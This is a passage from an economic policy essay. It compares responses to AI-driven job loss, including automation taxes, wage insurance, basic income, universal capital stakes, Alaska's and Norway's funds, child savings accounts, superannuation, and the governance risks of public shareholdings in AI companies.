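| Workers get half of all profits | $65.50 | $35.00 | $30.50 |
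| Retraining or wage insurance that replaces 65% of lost pay | $68.25 | $52.50 | $15.75 |
| Tax of $31.50 per automated task | $35.00 | $35.00 | $0 |

A UBI goes to people whether or not they lose their jobs, so it adds the same amount to a company's sales no matter how much the company automates. A profit tax reduces the gains and the costs of automation by the same percentage, so it doesn't change how much automation is most profitable.

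Giving workers shares helps slightly, because some of the extra profit goes to people who spend it in the industry. But companies wouldn't offer shares voluntarily to gain those sales, because each would get back only 5 cents in sales for every dollar of profit it gave away.

Retraining and wage insurance halve the gap by making each layoff less harmful, but companies would automate slightly more than before. Only the tax on automated tasks makes each company pay for the sales other companies lose when it automates.

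The difference between a profit tax and shares for workers arises because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that workers receive the tax money as a fixed sum, whereas income from shares varies with profits. If the government paid workers a fixed percentage of all profits, the two policies would have the same effect. A UBC fund that owned half of every company and paid its profits to people who spent like workers would also have that effect, but it would move the stopping point by only about a dollar, so UBC would do almost nothing about this problem.

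The problem may be smaller than the model implies. In the model's basic version, companies make the same quantity of goods however many people they lay off, so weaker spending lowers prices. The remaining customers therefore gain some of what the companies lose, but the model's measure of welfare leaves this gain out because it counts only money incomes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede a similar point for the version in which AI raises output. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and it has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending falls.

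If people who lost their jobs moved into better-paid ones, such as building data centres, companies would automate too little rather than too much. Judging from past layoffs, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, but they present over-automation as a danger rather than a current crisis. A tax on automation would also require the government to measure how much each company automates, and one country's tax could push the work abroad.

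### Combining the two, or switching between them

Several proposals would tie support to work now and leave universal payments for later. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists three kinds of policy.

1. Governments should collect much better data on how AI affects jobs.
2. They should encourage employment through wage insurance, tax breaks for keeping staff, training grants and help with matching people to jobs. Amodei would readily accept some inefficiency, which he expects AI's productivity gains to offset.
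3. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, many people will need long-term income support. This could be a UBI, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, or universal capital accounts.

In its policy framework, Anthropic ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends wage insurance, retention credits, and investment accounts that would gradually cover all working-age adults and could hold shares in AI companies. At about 10%, it recommends extending unemployment insurance and making monthly payments to people whose insurance has run out or who can't find a first job. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, unemployment benefits would move towards one flat amount for everyone, and the government might add a UBI, public wealth funds or shares for workers. Anthropic doesn't yet endorse specific policies for raising or sharing money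 at that last stage.

Amodei mentions capital accounts as a response to permanent job loss, while Anthropic would open them before any visible disruption because investments need time to grow. Anthropic is right about the timing, but even an early start requires a large deposit. After ten years of growth at 5%, a $10,000 deposit would pay only about $650 a year at a 4% payout rate. Anthropic accepts that the accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

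Anthropic also warns that some work-linked policies could make a lasting loss of jobs harder to deal with, because they tie income more closely to employment. It expects some of them to be phased out if unemployment keeps rising. That could be difficult, since companies that receive retention credits would lobby to keep them.

Unemployment is a poor signal for when to switch, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. If 17 million of 170 million people in the labour force had no job, the rate would be 10%. If 9 million of them then gave up looking, it would fall to 5% without anyone finding work. Income can also move to owners while nearly everyone keeps their job, as in the US recently, when labour's share of income was at a record low and unemployment was also low.

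Anthropic would therefore watch wages, labour-force participation and the labour share as well. The labour share is also a flawed trigger, because profits often fall faster than pay in a recession, so the share can rise while people are losing their jobs. It would make more sense to base temporary help on unemployment, and permanent changes on several years of data on employment and the labour share.

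A payment funded by a fixed percentage of capital income would grow as wages fell as a share of national income. Ten per cent of capital income is 4% of national income when the labour share is 60%, 7% when it is 30% and 9% when it is 10%. The payment needs no trigger, so Congress wouldn't have to agree on when wages had become too small a source of income.

A job guarantee would instead try to preserve the link between work and income. Anthropic's plan for the highest level of unemployment comes close to one, since it would spend some of the gains from AI on work in care, education and the community. Ten million full-time jobs at $15 an hour would cost about $312 billion a year in wages, or about 1% of US output, not counting managers and equipment. That money is well spent if the country needs the work. But if AI could do the work better, the government would in effect be paying people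 a basic income on condition that they gave up 40 hours a week.

### Which conditions favour which kind of support

Which support helps most depends mainly on whether people can find another job. If they can but the pay is too low, a tax credit gives them the most money for a given budget. If they need time to find one, unemployment insurance helps them more than a dividend of a few hundred dollars, and wage insurance can make a lower-paid job easier to accept.

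UBC has an advantage when the labour share falls but employment doesn't. Unemployment insurance pays nothing in this case, because nobody has lost a job, and a tax credit reaches only the lowest paid. A worker on an average wage would see profits grow faster than her pay, and a stake would give her part of those profits. A UBI funded by a tax on capital income would do the same.

If jobs disappear for good, most work-linked support fails even when the government has plenty of money, because new generations never qualify. Only a job guarantee would still reach them, as long as there was useful work for them to do. People would then need a payment that doesn't depend on work, and a fund could provide one only if the government had started building it much earlier. While the fund was growing, people would still depend on wages, tax credits and unemployment insurance.

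## What existing dividend funds and capital accounts have done

Russia, Czechoslovakia and several other formerly communist countries issued vouchers in the 1990s to give every citizen a large stake in productive assets, but hardly any other government has tried to do this. The other evidence comes from schemes that are smaller or only partly resemble UBC. They help to test whether dividends discourage people from working, whether payments continue after a change of government, and whether accounts build wealth for people who have none.

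| Scheme | Who takes part | What each person has | How it falls short of UBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | Nearly all residents | An equal yearly payment | The legislature sets the amount |
| Norway's oil fund | The whole country, through the state budget | Public services and lower taxes | Nobody has a personal claim |
| SEED for Oklahoma Kids | About 1,350 children born in 2007 | $1,000 at birth, for education | It is a small trial, and the money runs out |
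| Britain's Child Trust Fund | Children born from September 2002 to early January 2011 | Usually £250 or £500 at birth | It left out everyone older or younger |
| Connecticut's baby bonds | Children born since July 2023 to poorer families | $3,200 at birth | Richer families and adults get nothing |
| Trump Accounts | Children under 18 | An account, with $1,000 for some | Adults get nothing |
| Australian superannuation | Employees | 12% of their pay, invested until about age 60 | People without wages get nothing |

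### Do dividends make people work less?

Alaska's dividend is the closest of these to UBC. The state has put part of its oil income into the Permanent Fund since 1977, and since 1982 it has sent residents of all ages an equal yearly payment. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) reports that the fund was worth $86.3 billion. That is about $117,000 for each of roughly 740,000 Alaskans.

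People with more unearned income can afford to work less. It is hard to tell from Alaska alone whether they do, because oil prices also affect jobs there. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, therefore compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states, which for employment was mainly Utah and Wyoming. They chose the weights so that the mix resembled Alaska before the dividend began. They also ran the comparison on states without a dividend to see how large a gap could arise by chance.

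After Alaska began paying its dividend in 1982, the share of people with jobs was about the same there as in the comparison mix of other states. The share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher, an increase of 17%. Some Alaskans may have cut their hours while others took a part-time job instead of none, but the totals don't show how many did each.

The money may still have affected people's willingness to work. Jones and Marinescu think Alaskans spent their dividends at local businesses, which then hired more people, and that this offset the loss of work. Employment did better in industries that sell mainly to Alaskans than in those that sell elsewhere, which fits their explanation. A later study by Andrew Bibler, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer also found both effects, and estimated that a $1,000 increase in the dividend reduced work by a little under 1% over the year.

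A national UBC scheme might not have the same offsetting effect. Alaska's dividend brings money into the state from oil exports and from investments around the world. If a government took shares from some residents and gave the dividends to others, part of the new spending would only replace what the old owners used to spend. And in a highly automated economy, shops could serve the extra customers without hiring anyone.

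The dividend is also small, averaging about $3,900 per household (Peck, 2023, *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*). A trial by the research organisation OpenResearch tested a larger payment, $12,000 a year, which would require a stake of $300,000 per person at a 4% payout rate. It gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. People who got the larger sum worked one to two hours a week less. They knew the money would stop, so a lifelong payment might have a larger effect.

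The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina shares half of its casino profits equally among its members, which is close to a small UBC scheme. In a 2010 study, Randall Akee and colleagues found that parents who each received about $4,000 a year worked no less than before. Children from the poorest households completed about one more year of education.

Fortune (2025) reports that some Alaskans spend the dividend on tyres or a winter holiday, while others living where groceries and heating are very expensive depend on it. The economist Lorenz Kueng found in 2018 that households spent about a quarter of it on everyday goods and services within three months. The richest households spent more than half, although they had plenty of savings and knew the money was coming. Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, estimated the same year that the dividend cut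 poverty among Indigenous people in rural Alaska from 28% to about 22%.

So moderate payments reduce poverty and seem to reduce work only slightly. The effect on work would matter less if there were few jobs anyway, but people would then have to live on their dividends. Alaska's dividend, at $1,200 a year, is too small to live on.

### Have the payments survived politics?

Alaska has paid a dividend from its fund every year since 1982, but the size of the dividend no longer depends on how well the fund does.

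A formula still in state law sets Alaska's total dividend payout at 10.5% of the fund's realised income over five years. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, the formula would give 600,000 people about $3,500 each. The state followed it until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money after a fall in oil prices had left a large budget deficit. Each Alaskan got $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

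A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them, because the state constitution lets the legislature decide each year how much to spend on dividends, subject to the governor's veto. The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payment. In 2018 the legislature began using the fund's earnings for ordinary state services as well. It now takes about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and spending more of that money on dividends leaves less for schools and roads.

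| Year | Payment per person | Energy relief included |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | None |
| 2016 | $1,022 | None |
| 2017 | $1,100 | None |
| 2018 | $1,600 | None |
| 2019 | $1,606 | None |
| 2020 | $992 | None |
| 2021 | $1,114 | None |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | None |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | None |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

The 2025 figure comes from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025) and the 2026 figure from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, or more than $3,000 in today's money.

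Budget negotiations now determine the size of Alaska's dividend. In April 2026 the state House passed a budget with a $1,500 dividend (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). By May, House and Senate leaders had settled on $1,000 plus $200 from unexpected oil revenue (Miami Herald, *Alaska House approves operating budget*). The 2024 dividend took 25% of what the legislature drew from the fund (Alaska Public Media, 2024, *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount*). The 2025 dividend cost about $0.6 billion, or about 0.7% of the fund.

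A dividend cut takes the same number of dollars from everyone. The 2016 veto cost a family of four about $4,100, or 14% of a $30,000 income but little more than 1% of a $300,000 income. Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, and a new income tax would have cost the richer family far more. Well-off voters therefore had a reason to prefer the smaller dividend.

Norway avoided this conflict by never promising anyone a payment. Its oil fund holds roughly $2 trillion, or about $360,000 for each of its 5.6 million people. Since 2001 Norwegian governments have followed a guideline to spend, over time, only the fund's expected return after inflation. They estimated that return at 4% until 2017 and have since used 3%, which comes to nearly $11,000 per person a year. All of it goes into the state budget and pays for roughly a quarter of government spending.

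Norway's fund has kept growing under governments of the left and the right, which shows that a democracy can hold a very large fund for decades without depleting it or paying citizens a dividend. But Norway also taxes wages and consumption heavily, so its politicians have needed the fund less than Alaska's politicians have needed theirs. If automation reduced revenue from wage taxes, a country with a public fund could end up closer to Alaska's position, with schools and dividends competing for the same returns.

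Neither place has paid a dividend that made up most of people's income. Voters would presumably fight harder to keep such a payment than to keep $1,000, but a government short of money would also save far more by cutting it.

### Do small accounts build wealth?

An account in a child's own name might be harder to cut than a yearly payment. Supporters also hope it would encourage families to save. The best evidence comes from SEED for Oklahoma Kids, a randomised trial that began in 2007 with 2,704 newborns. The state treasurer opened an education savings account for 1,358 of them and put $1,000 in each. Their parents could also get $100 for opening accounts of their own and have some of their savings matched. The other 1,346 children received nothing.

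By the end of 2024, the state-owned accounts held about $2,600 on average, according to Farrington (2026), in *Oklahoma Gave Babies $1,000 In 529 Plans*. They had grown by nearly 6% a year, but after inflation the $2,600 was worth only about $1,700 in 2007 dollars. Including the parents' own accounts, the average was about $5,000 per child, though totals can differ widely between children because only a minority of parents saved in accounts of their own.

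In their mid-teens, children in the trial who had accounts were also more hopeful about the future and had stronger maths skills, according to the Mott Foundation's *Seeding the future*. These differences are more surprising than the higher balances, since the $1,000 deposit was bound to grow and leave the children with more money whatever their parents did.

The children began to turn 18 in 2025. Farrington reports that in the first year 150 of them, or about 11%, used their accounts to pay for college or trade school. They withdrew $2,330 each on average, typically the whole balance. Children from different backgrounds used the money at similar rates, whereas the education accounts that parents have to open themselves are mostly held by richer families. Researchers can't tell from withdrawals alone whether anyone went to college because of the account, and would need to compare the children's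 enrolment with the control group's.

Through the Child Trust Fund, the British government gave most children born between September 2002 and early January 2011 a voucher for £250, or £500 if their family was poor. Parents could choose an account for the voucher and add money to it. If they did nothing for a year, the tax authority opened an account for the child. It did this for more than a quarter of about six million children. Nobody could withdraw the money before the child turned 18.

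In 2025 about 750,000 of those children, by then aged 18 to 23, had not claimed their accounts, roughly a fifth of everyone whose account had matured. The unclaimed accounts held a little over £2,200 each on average. Some owners had moved house, and others didn't know they had an account, especially if the tax authority had opened it. Automatic enrolment got the money invested but didn't ensure that the owners knew about it. Paying the money straight into bank accounts would have avoided most of these problems.

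The politics went differently from Alaska's. In 2010, a new government cut the payments to save money and then ended them for new babies, only about five years after the first accounts opened. It left the existing accounts alone, because personal ownership protected the money children already had.

Connecticut's baby bonds go only to children from poorer families. The state invests $3,200 for every baby born since July 2023 whose birth was covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. About 15,000 babies a year qualify. Parents don't have to apply and can't add money, so the scheme can't widen the gap between rich and poor children. Recipients who live in Connecticut and have taken a financial education course can use the money between the ages of 18 and 30 for education, a home or a business in the state, or retirement savings.

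The state has estimated that each deposit could be worth about $11,000 when the child turns 18, which would require a return of about 7% a year. At the 5% used elsewhere in these calculations, the deposit would grow to about $7,700, and a 4% payout would be $308 a year. No one can claim the money before 2041, so there are no results yet.

The effect of baby bonds on wealth gaps depends heavily on their size. In a simulation published in 2020, the economist Naomi Zewde tested deposits of up to about $50,000, with the largest going to children in the poorest families. The programme reduced the ratio of median white wealth to median Black wealth among young Americans from about 16 to 1.4.

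These accounts are meant to help people start their working lives, and most holders will use them to study or to get established. That helps if a degree leads to a better job. But if machines did most of the work, training would be a poor investment, and a few thousand dollars would support a person for only a few months.

### Trump Accounts

The United States began a national version of these accounts in July 2026. Under the U.S. Code's *Trump accounts* section, a child needs only to be under 18 at the end of the year and have a Social Security number valid for work. The law limits the government's $1,000 to US citizens born from 2025 to 2028. The IRS's *Trump Accounts* page gives the same rules, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Accounts* (2026) lists US citizenship as a condition for any account, which the law does not require.

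An adult has to claim the account and also request the $1,000 deposit. Enrolment therefore differs widely depending on whether one counts accounts claimed or deposits requested.

| What officials or reporters counted | Number of children | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up by their parents | 4 million | End of March 2026 |
| Signed up by their parents | 7 million | Late July |
| Have an account, mostly through automatic enrolment | Nearly 70 million | 1 December |
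| Have received the $1,000 | 1.7 million | Early December |

The March figure is from the IRS's *4 million children have been signed up for Trump Accounts*, and the July figure is from Bramwell's *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says* (2026). The jump to nearly 70 million came after the Treasury finished opening accounts automatically on 1 October. The 1.7 million who have the deposit are only about a quarter of those eligible, according to a Wall Street Journal estimate in Political Wire's *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* (2026).

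*Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly* (Primack, 2026) gives three reasons for the slow sign-up: many parents haven't heard of the accounts, some dislike the president's name on them, and signing up takes a lot of clicks and sensitive information. *Trump Accounts* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a September survey in which 65% of parents whose children qualified for the deposit had heard of the programme, so lack of awareness can explain only part of the shortfall. EconoTimes also reports that a college grant in Maine reached about 40% of children when parents had to opt in. In Oklahoma, where parents didn't have to do anything, every child in the treatment group got the money.

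Participation may rise soon. Parents claimed nearly a million accounts over the Thanksgiving weekend, which Primack attributes largely to SpaceX's planned gift, and most big tax-filing services will let parents claim accounts next year. The law lets the Treasury open accounts without the parents' involvement, but it still requires an adult to request the $1,000. Congress could change that requirement when it decides whether to continue the deposits after 2028.

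Families, friends and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year to a child's account. Employers can contribute up to $2,500 of that, and the employee owes no income tax on it at the time. Gifts from charities and state governments don't count towards the limit if they go equally to all the children in an area or age group. Until the year the child turns 18, the money must stay in low-fee index funds of mainly US shares. After that, ordinary retirement account rules apply, including a 10% penalty on many withdrawals before age 59½, though not on those for higher education.

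By late November more than three million people had contributed over $1 billion to Trump Accounts, which held more than $9 billion in total, according to a Treasury statement in Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026). Much of that total probably comes from the $6.25 billion pledged by the technology billionaire Michael Dell and his wife, which provides $250 each for 25 million children in areas that aren't rich. Their pledge, the families' $1 billion and about $1.7 billion in federal deposits add up to almost exactly $9 billion. But Dell said in late November that parents had yet to claim over 90% of his gift.

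Children whose families can add money will gain far more than other children. At a 5% return and a 4% payout rate, the $1,000 alone would pay only about $96 a year from age 18. If a family also adds $5,000 every year, the child would have about $143,000 at 18, which would pay about $5,700 a year.

The Treasury points to how many ordinary families take part. Bramwell reports that 86% of participants come from families that earn less than $200,000 a year, which is roughly the share of all American households that earn less than that. Datoc (2026) reports in *Trump Accounts draw $125 million in contributions in first five days* that 60% of contributions in that period were below $100, but small contributions can make up a much smaller share of the money. For example, if 60 people give $50 each and 10 people give $5,000 each, the small gifts are most of the contributions but only 6% of the money.

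The accounts could still reduce inequality in some ways. The Congressional Research Service notes that $1,000 is a larger percentage gain for a child with little wealth. But tax relief on investment growth increases inequality, because it saves more money for families in higher tax brackets. Employer contributions may increase it too. If companies offer them the way they offer retirement plans, the contributions will mostly reach well-paid workers, since 83% of the best-paid tenth of workers have access to a retirement plan, compared with 36% of the lowest-paid tenth. CLASP, an anti-poverty group, predicts in its *530A Accounts FAQ* (2026) that the rich will get richer while other families see smaller gains. Some of that gap would exist without the accounts, because rich families might have saved the same money elsewhere.

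The first children to get the $1,000 will turn 18 in 2043, so the effect on their wealth can only be forecast. If paid work disappeared before then, most parents would have nothing to add, and their employers' contributions would end with their jobs. Families who live on capital income could keep paying in $5,000 a year, so the gap between the accounts would be wider than it is likely to be now.

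### Large accounts funded from wages

Among the broad systems of personal accounts covered here, only Australia's has grown large. Since 1992 the law has required employers to pay part of each worker's wages into a superannuation fund, which invests the money until the worker retires. The rate began at 3% for smaller employers and 4% for larger ones, and reached 12% in July 2025. The funds now hold more than A$4 trillion, which is about one and a half times the country's annual output, or roughly A$150,000 per person.

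By comparison, a $300,000 stake for every American would be worth more than three times US yearly output. Australia has taken over 30 years to build about half that relative to the size of its economy, although it started at a low rate and some older people have already spent their savings.

Most of the money in Australia's compulsory superannuation accounts is new saving. In a 2007 paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia, Ellis Connolly estimated that households cut their other saving by only 10 to 30 cents for each dollar of compulsory contributions. But the Grattan Institute, a think tank, found in 2020 that workers bore about 80% of the cost of an increase in the contribution rate through slower wage growth within a few years. So superannuation mostly turns workers' pay into capital and takes little from existing owners, unlike an equity levy.

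Superannuation has made share ownership far more common in Australia. Most workers now own part of many large companies through their funds, and superannuation is less concentrated among richer households than shares people buy for themselves. But the best-off fifth of households still own more than half of it, and the median woman close to retirement has about a quarter less than the median man, mainly because women have earned less. Tax relief adds to the inequality because the government taxes most contributions at 15%, which saves a high earner much more than a low earner.

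To see how wages affect a person's balance, suppose someone earns A$100,000 a year, pays 12% of it into a fund that returns 5% a year, and retires after 40 years. The table leaves out taxes, fees and pay rises.

| Years in work | Balance at retirement |
|---|---|
| All 40 years | A$1,450,000 |
| The first 10 years only | A$650,000 |
| The last 10 years only | A$150,000 |
| None | A$0 |

Someone who lost their job to automation in mid-career would keep a useful amount of capital in their superannuation account, and it would continue to grow. In that respect, superannuation would protect people better than unemployment insurance, which runs out. But they couldn't normally withdraw the money until about 60, and a young person who never found a job would have no account, however fast everyone else's shares rose. Australia already supports older people who have little superannuation through a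 pension funded from general taxes. If most young people never earned wages, the country would need another source of money for their contributions, and superannuation offers no precedent for that.

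## Control, conflicts of interest and financial risk

Australian workers own part of many large companies through their superannuation, but the people who run the funds vote at shareholder meetings on their behalf. Any UBC scheme has to settle who votes, because a share carries several powers, and each can legally be held by someone different.

### Who would use a shareholder's powers

The owner of an ordinary share gets part of whatever the company pays out, can sell the share, and votes on directors and on big decisions such as mergers. The board of directors, not the shareholders, hires and fires the chief executive, so a board seat gives far more influence than a vote at the annual meeting.

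In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which forms of public ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. The table applies that distinction to five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who votes for the public | Who can sell | Does the public get income? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund run by a ministry | Officials | The ministry | Yes |
| Fund run by an independent commission | Commissioners | The commission | Yes |
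| Individual accounts | The holders or their fund managers | The holders, unless the law stops them | Yes |
| Fund with non-voting shares | Nobody | The fund | Yes |
| Golden share | The government, on a few listed matters | Usually nobody | No |

Individual accounts might not give citizens much say in how companies are run. If the accounts hold index funds, as Trump Accounts do, the fund manager usually votes the shares. A few investment firms, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, already cast a large part of the votes at big American companies. Universal accounts would add to their power unless each holder could tell them how to vote.

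Owning half the shares doesn't always bring half the votes, because founders of technology companies often keep shares with ten votes each. Suppose a company has 90 ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder has 10 shares with ten votes each, giving her 100 of the 190 votes. If the company issues 100 ordinary shares to a public fund, the fund owns half the company but has only 34% of the votes, the same as the founder. Avi-Yonah describes a design by Bearer-Friend and Polcz in which the fund would receive each class of share in proportion to the shares already issued. The fund would then have half the votes, and the founder would have 26%.

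### Would a government go easy on companies it owns?

A government that profits from AI companies has a reason to regulate them less. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who write about technology and democracy, make this argument in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security. They share Bernie Sanders’ aims but expect public ownership to encourage the government to remove regulations, suppress competition and let companies exploit workers and users. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake would double too, so its managers would promote chip sales as keenly as any private investor.

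Governments already have a financial interest in AI companies' profits because they tax them. Suppose a safety rule costs AI companies $10 billion a year. At a tax rate of 21%, the US government loses $2.1 billion. If a public fund also owns half of each company, it loses half of the remaining $7.9 billion, which brings the public's total loss to about $6 billion. Owning half of the companies would therefore roughly triple the public's interest in their profits.

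The rule might still be worth having. If it prevents $20 billion of harm to citizens, they are better off even after losing $6 billion. The danger is that only the $6 billion appears in the budget. This danger is greater if the harm falls on a small group, or on people abroad, while every citizen shares the dividend.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite Norway as a warning. They say its wealth fund hasn't steered the oil companies it partly owns towards greener policies, and that the government's dependence on such companies has held back climate action. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* adds that Norway still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic. Yet Wilkins and Tucker use the same fund to show that shareholder votes can serve the public. The fund has voted to limit executive pay and promote hiring women, and the government has told it to press more than 7,000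 companies to reach net-zero emissions by 2050.

The two accounts mostly concern different money. Norway's wealth fund invests only abroad and owns small parts of thousands of companies, so no single industry matters much to it. The government's financial interest in Norwegian oil comes from a 78% tax on oil companies' profits, direct stakes in oil fields and two-thirds of the shares in the oil company Equinor. The tax brings in more than the stakes do. Norway is therefore good evidence that a government protects an industry it depends on, but it does little to show that owning shares is worse than collecting taxes.

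Intel is a closer test of what happens when a government becomes a shareholder. According to LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, Intel was due to receive $5.7 billion in grants as it met performance targets. When the Trump administration took shares instead, it dropped those conditions. It also gave up its rights to reclaim money or share in profits under a $2.2 billion grant it had already paid. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

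So the public lost some control over Intel by becoming an owner. But the administration gave up the conditions as part of the deal, so the case doesn't show whether owning shares has since made officials more lenient. They now have more reason to be lenient, because the stake is worth five times what the government paid, according to Wilkins and Tucker.

Older US government shareholdings are less useful as evidence because the government generally planned to hold them only until a crisis had passed. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* lists a majority stake in the bank Continental Illinois in 1984, stakes in banks and General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis, and rights to buy airline shares during the pandemic. General Motors is the most relevant, since the government also regulated the safety of its cars. The safety agency failed to investigate faulty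 ignition switches, and the company later paid compensation for 124 deaths. But government ownership can't be the whole explanation, because the agency first passed over the problem in 2007, before the government owned any shares, and did so again in 2010, when the government was the largest shareholder.

AI companies may be counting on better treatment from government in return for public stakes. Schneier and Nathan Sanders think AI billionaires are open to such stakes because they expect favourable policies to be worth more than the shares they give up. Prospect suggests that Altman may regard 5% of OpenAI as a low price for protection from regulation, or for a ban on Chinese competitors' models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions another theory, that he wants government contracts.

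Nobody has shown that any of these is his motive, but the arithmetic makes them plausible. Owners who give away 5% of a company recover their loss once favourable treatment raises its value by 5.3%, while owners who give away 50% need its value to double. They can therefore profit much more easily from giving up a small voluntary stake than a large compulsory one. But a large stake gives the government more reason to protect the company.

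### Taxes and public AI as alternatives

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would use separate policies to raise money and to gain influence. They prefer to raise money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use. To gain influence, they propose a public option, meaning AI models that public institutions develop and run. Private companies would have to match these models to win customers.

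Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public servants and university researchers built with licensed data and existing public supercomputers. They concede that it doesn't seriously compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models on performance, but rate it far higher on transparency and sustainability.

An energy tax would reduce but not end the conflict of interest. A government that relied on the revenue would want more data centres, much as Norway's government wants more oil fields. But it would gain nothing from high prices or a monopoly, because the tax depends on electricity use, not profit. For the same reason, the tax would collect little from a company that earned large rents while using little power.

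A public model would be most useful to customers who value openness more than performance, perhaps including courts and schools. It would put little pressure on a company whose models could do things the public one couldn't, and it wouldn't stop that company from releasing something dangerous. A country could have both a public model and UBC, but the model wouldn't replace the income from UBC, because it wouldn't pay anyone a dividend.

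### A public voice or political pressure?

Supporters of the Sanders bill want the government to have influence over AI companies. Writing for LPE Project, Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that voting shares and board seats would give the public a voice in decisions that affect the whole country. Wilkins and Tucker consider money a fairly small part of the case, because they expect dividends of only tens of billions of dollars a year. They point out that voters don't elect OpenAI's board and can't decide whether a model should put accuracy ahead of keeping users engaged, or whether new data centres run on gas or wind.

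Their American example is US Steel, which the Trump administration forced to reopen a plant in Granite City, Illinois, within months of gaining partial control. The government's power there comes from its golden share, so the example shows how quickly control rights can work but does not support taking a share of the profits.

Critics fear this kind of intervention. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* argues that a government that shares in companies' profits will inevitably start to direct those companies, and then whole sectors. "Inevitably" is too strong, since the US government has taxed profits for more than a century and lets Intel's board decide how to vote the government's shares on most matters. But politicians have a reason to override managers when the benefit is visible, such as a reopened steel plant, and the cost is spread among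 shareholders.

State ownership needn't ruin a technology company. Taiwan's government supplied nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987 and still owns about 6% of the company, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that government ownership of important technology companies reliably leads to stagnation and cronyism. TSMC is a large exception, though one success doesn't prove that governments invest well.

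A more specific worry is that government stakes could reduce competition. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that companies could use government directors to lobby for rules that keep rivals out, and could gain an advantage in federal contracting. Senator Mike Rounds told the news column *Debatable* that he didn't want the government tied to one or two companies when another might develop a better product. Taking a stake in every large AI company would partly address his concern, but the government would still have a reason to protect those companies from newcomers.

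Unlike steelmakers, AI companies also influence what people know. *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, objects that the government would part-own companies that shape what Americans "ask, read, write, and believe". A public director can press for more favorable answers about the president as well as for more accurate answers.

Non-voting shares would not give the government a vote in how a company is run. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* suggests that governments could hold small non-voting stakes, or rights to buy shares later, in AI companies that benefit from public help. The government would still profit from companies it regulates, so its conflict of interest would remain. It could also still put pressure on companies in other ways. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that federal directives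 forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline, even though the government owned no part of the company.

The bill's main protection against political pressure is a commission that Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare to the Federal Reserve. But Reason reports that its seven members would serve five-year terms. If these were evenly staggered, a president would fill five or six seats in a four-year term. Federal Reserve governors serve for 14 years, so a president normally fills two of seven. The bill's limit on members from one party would help, but the commission's membership would still turn over much faster than the Federal Reserve's. The commission's independence also wouldn't remove Congress's conflict of interest, since Congress would both spend the fund's payouts and write the laws on AI.

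The fund's directors would have to vote for certain aims, but larger payments to citizens aren't among them. Reason magazine concludes that the fund would fail, because a business that acts against its financial interests can't expect to stay profitable. That goes too far, since solvency is one of the aims and people might gladly give up $100 of a $1,000 payment for safer AI. A better objection is that private shareholders would bear half the cost of whatever the directors chose, so every public goal would look half as expensive as it was.

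Wilkins and Tucker accept that a government could misuse its shareholder votes, for example to enrich the president's family. They also mention a bill in Alaska's legislature that would direct the state's fund to oppose sustainability standards. They propose that Congress oversee how the government votes its shares, as it oversees regulators. This would help only when Congress was willing to challenge the president.

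### AI shares or a share of everything

Investors need large stakes in a few companies to gain control over AI, but these provide a less dependable income than small stakes in many companies.

The table compares a stake in AI developers alone with a stake in the whole stock market, using a hypothetical example. AI developers initially make up 10% of the market's total value, and all other companies, including chipmakers, make up 90%. AI then spreads through the economy and raises the total value by 30%. Each citizen has a $300,000 stake that pays out 4% a year, or $12,000 at the start.

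| | Developers keep the gains | Other companies get the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Value of AI developers | Four times as high | 60% lower |
| Value of all other companies | Unchanged | 40% higher |
| Yearly payment from an AI-only stake | $48,000 | $4,800 |
| Yearly payment from a broad index | $15,600 | $15,600 |

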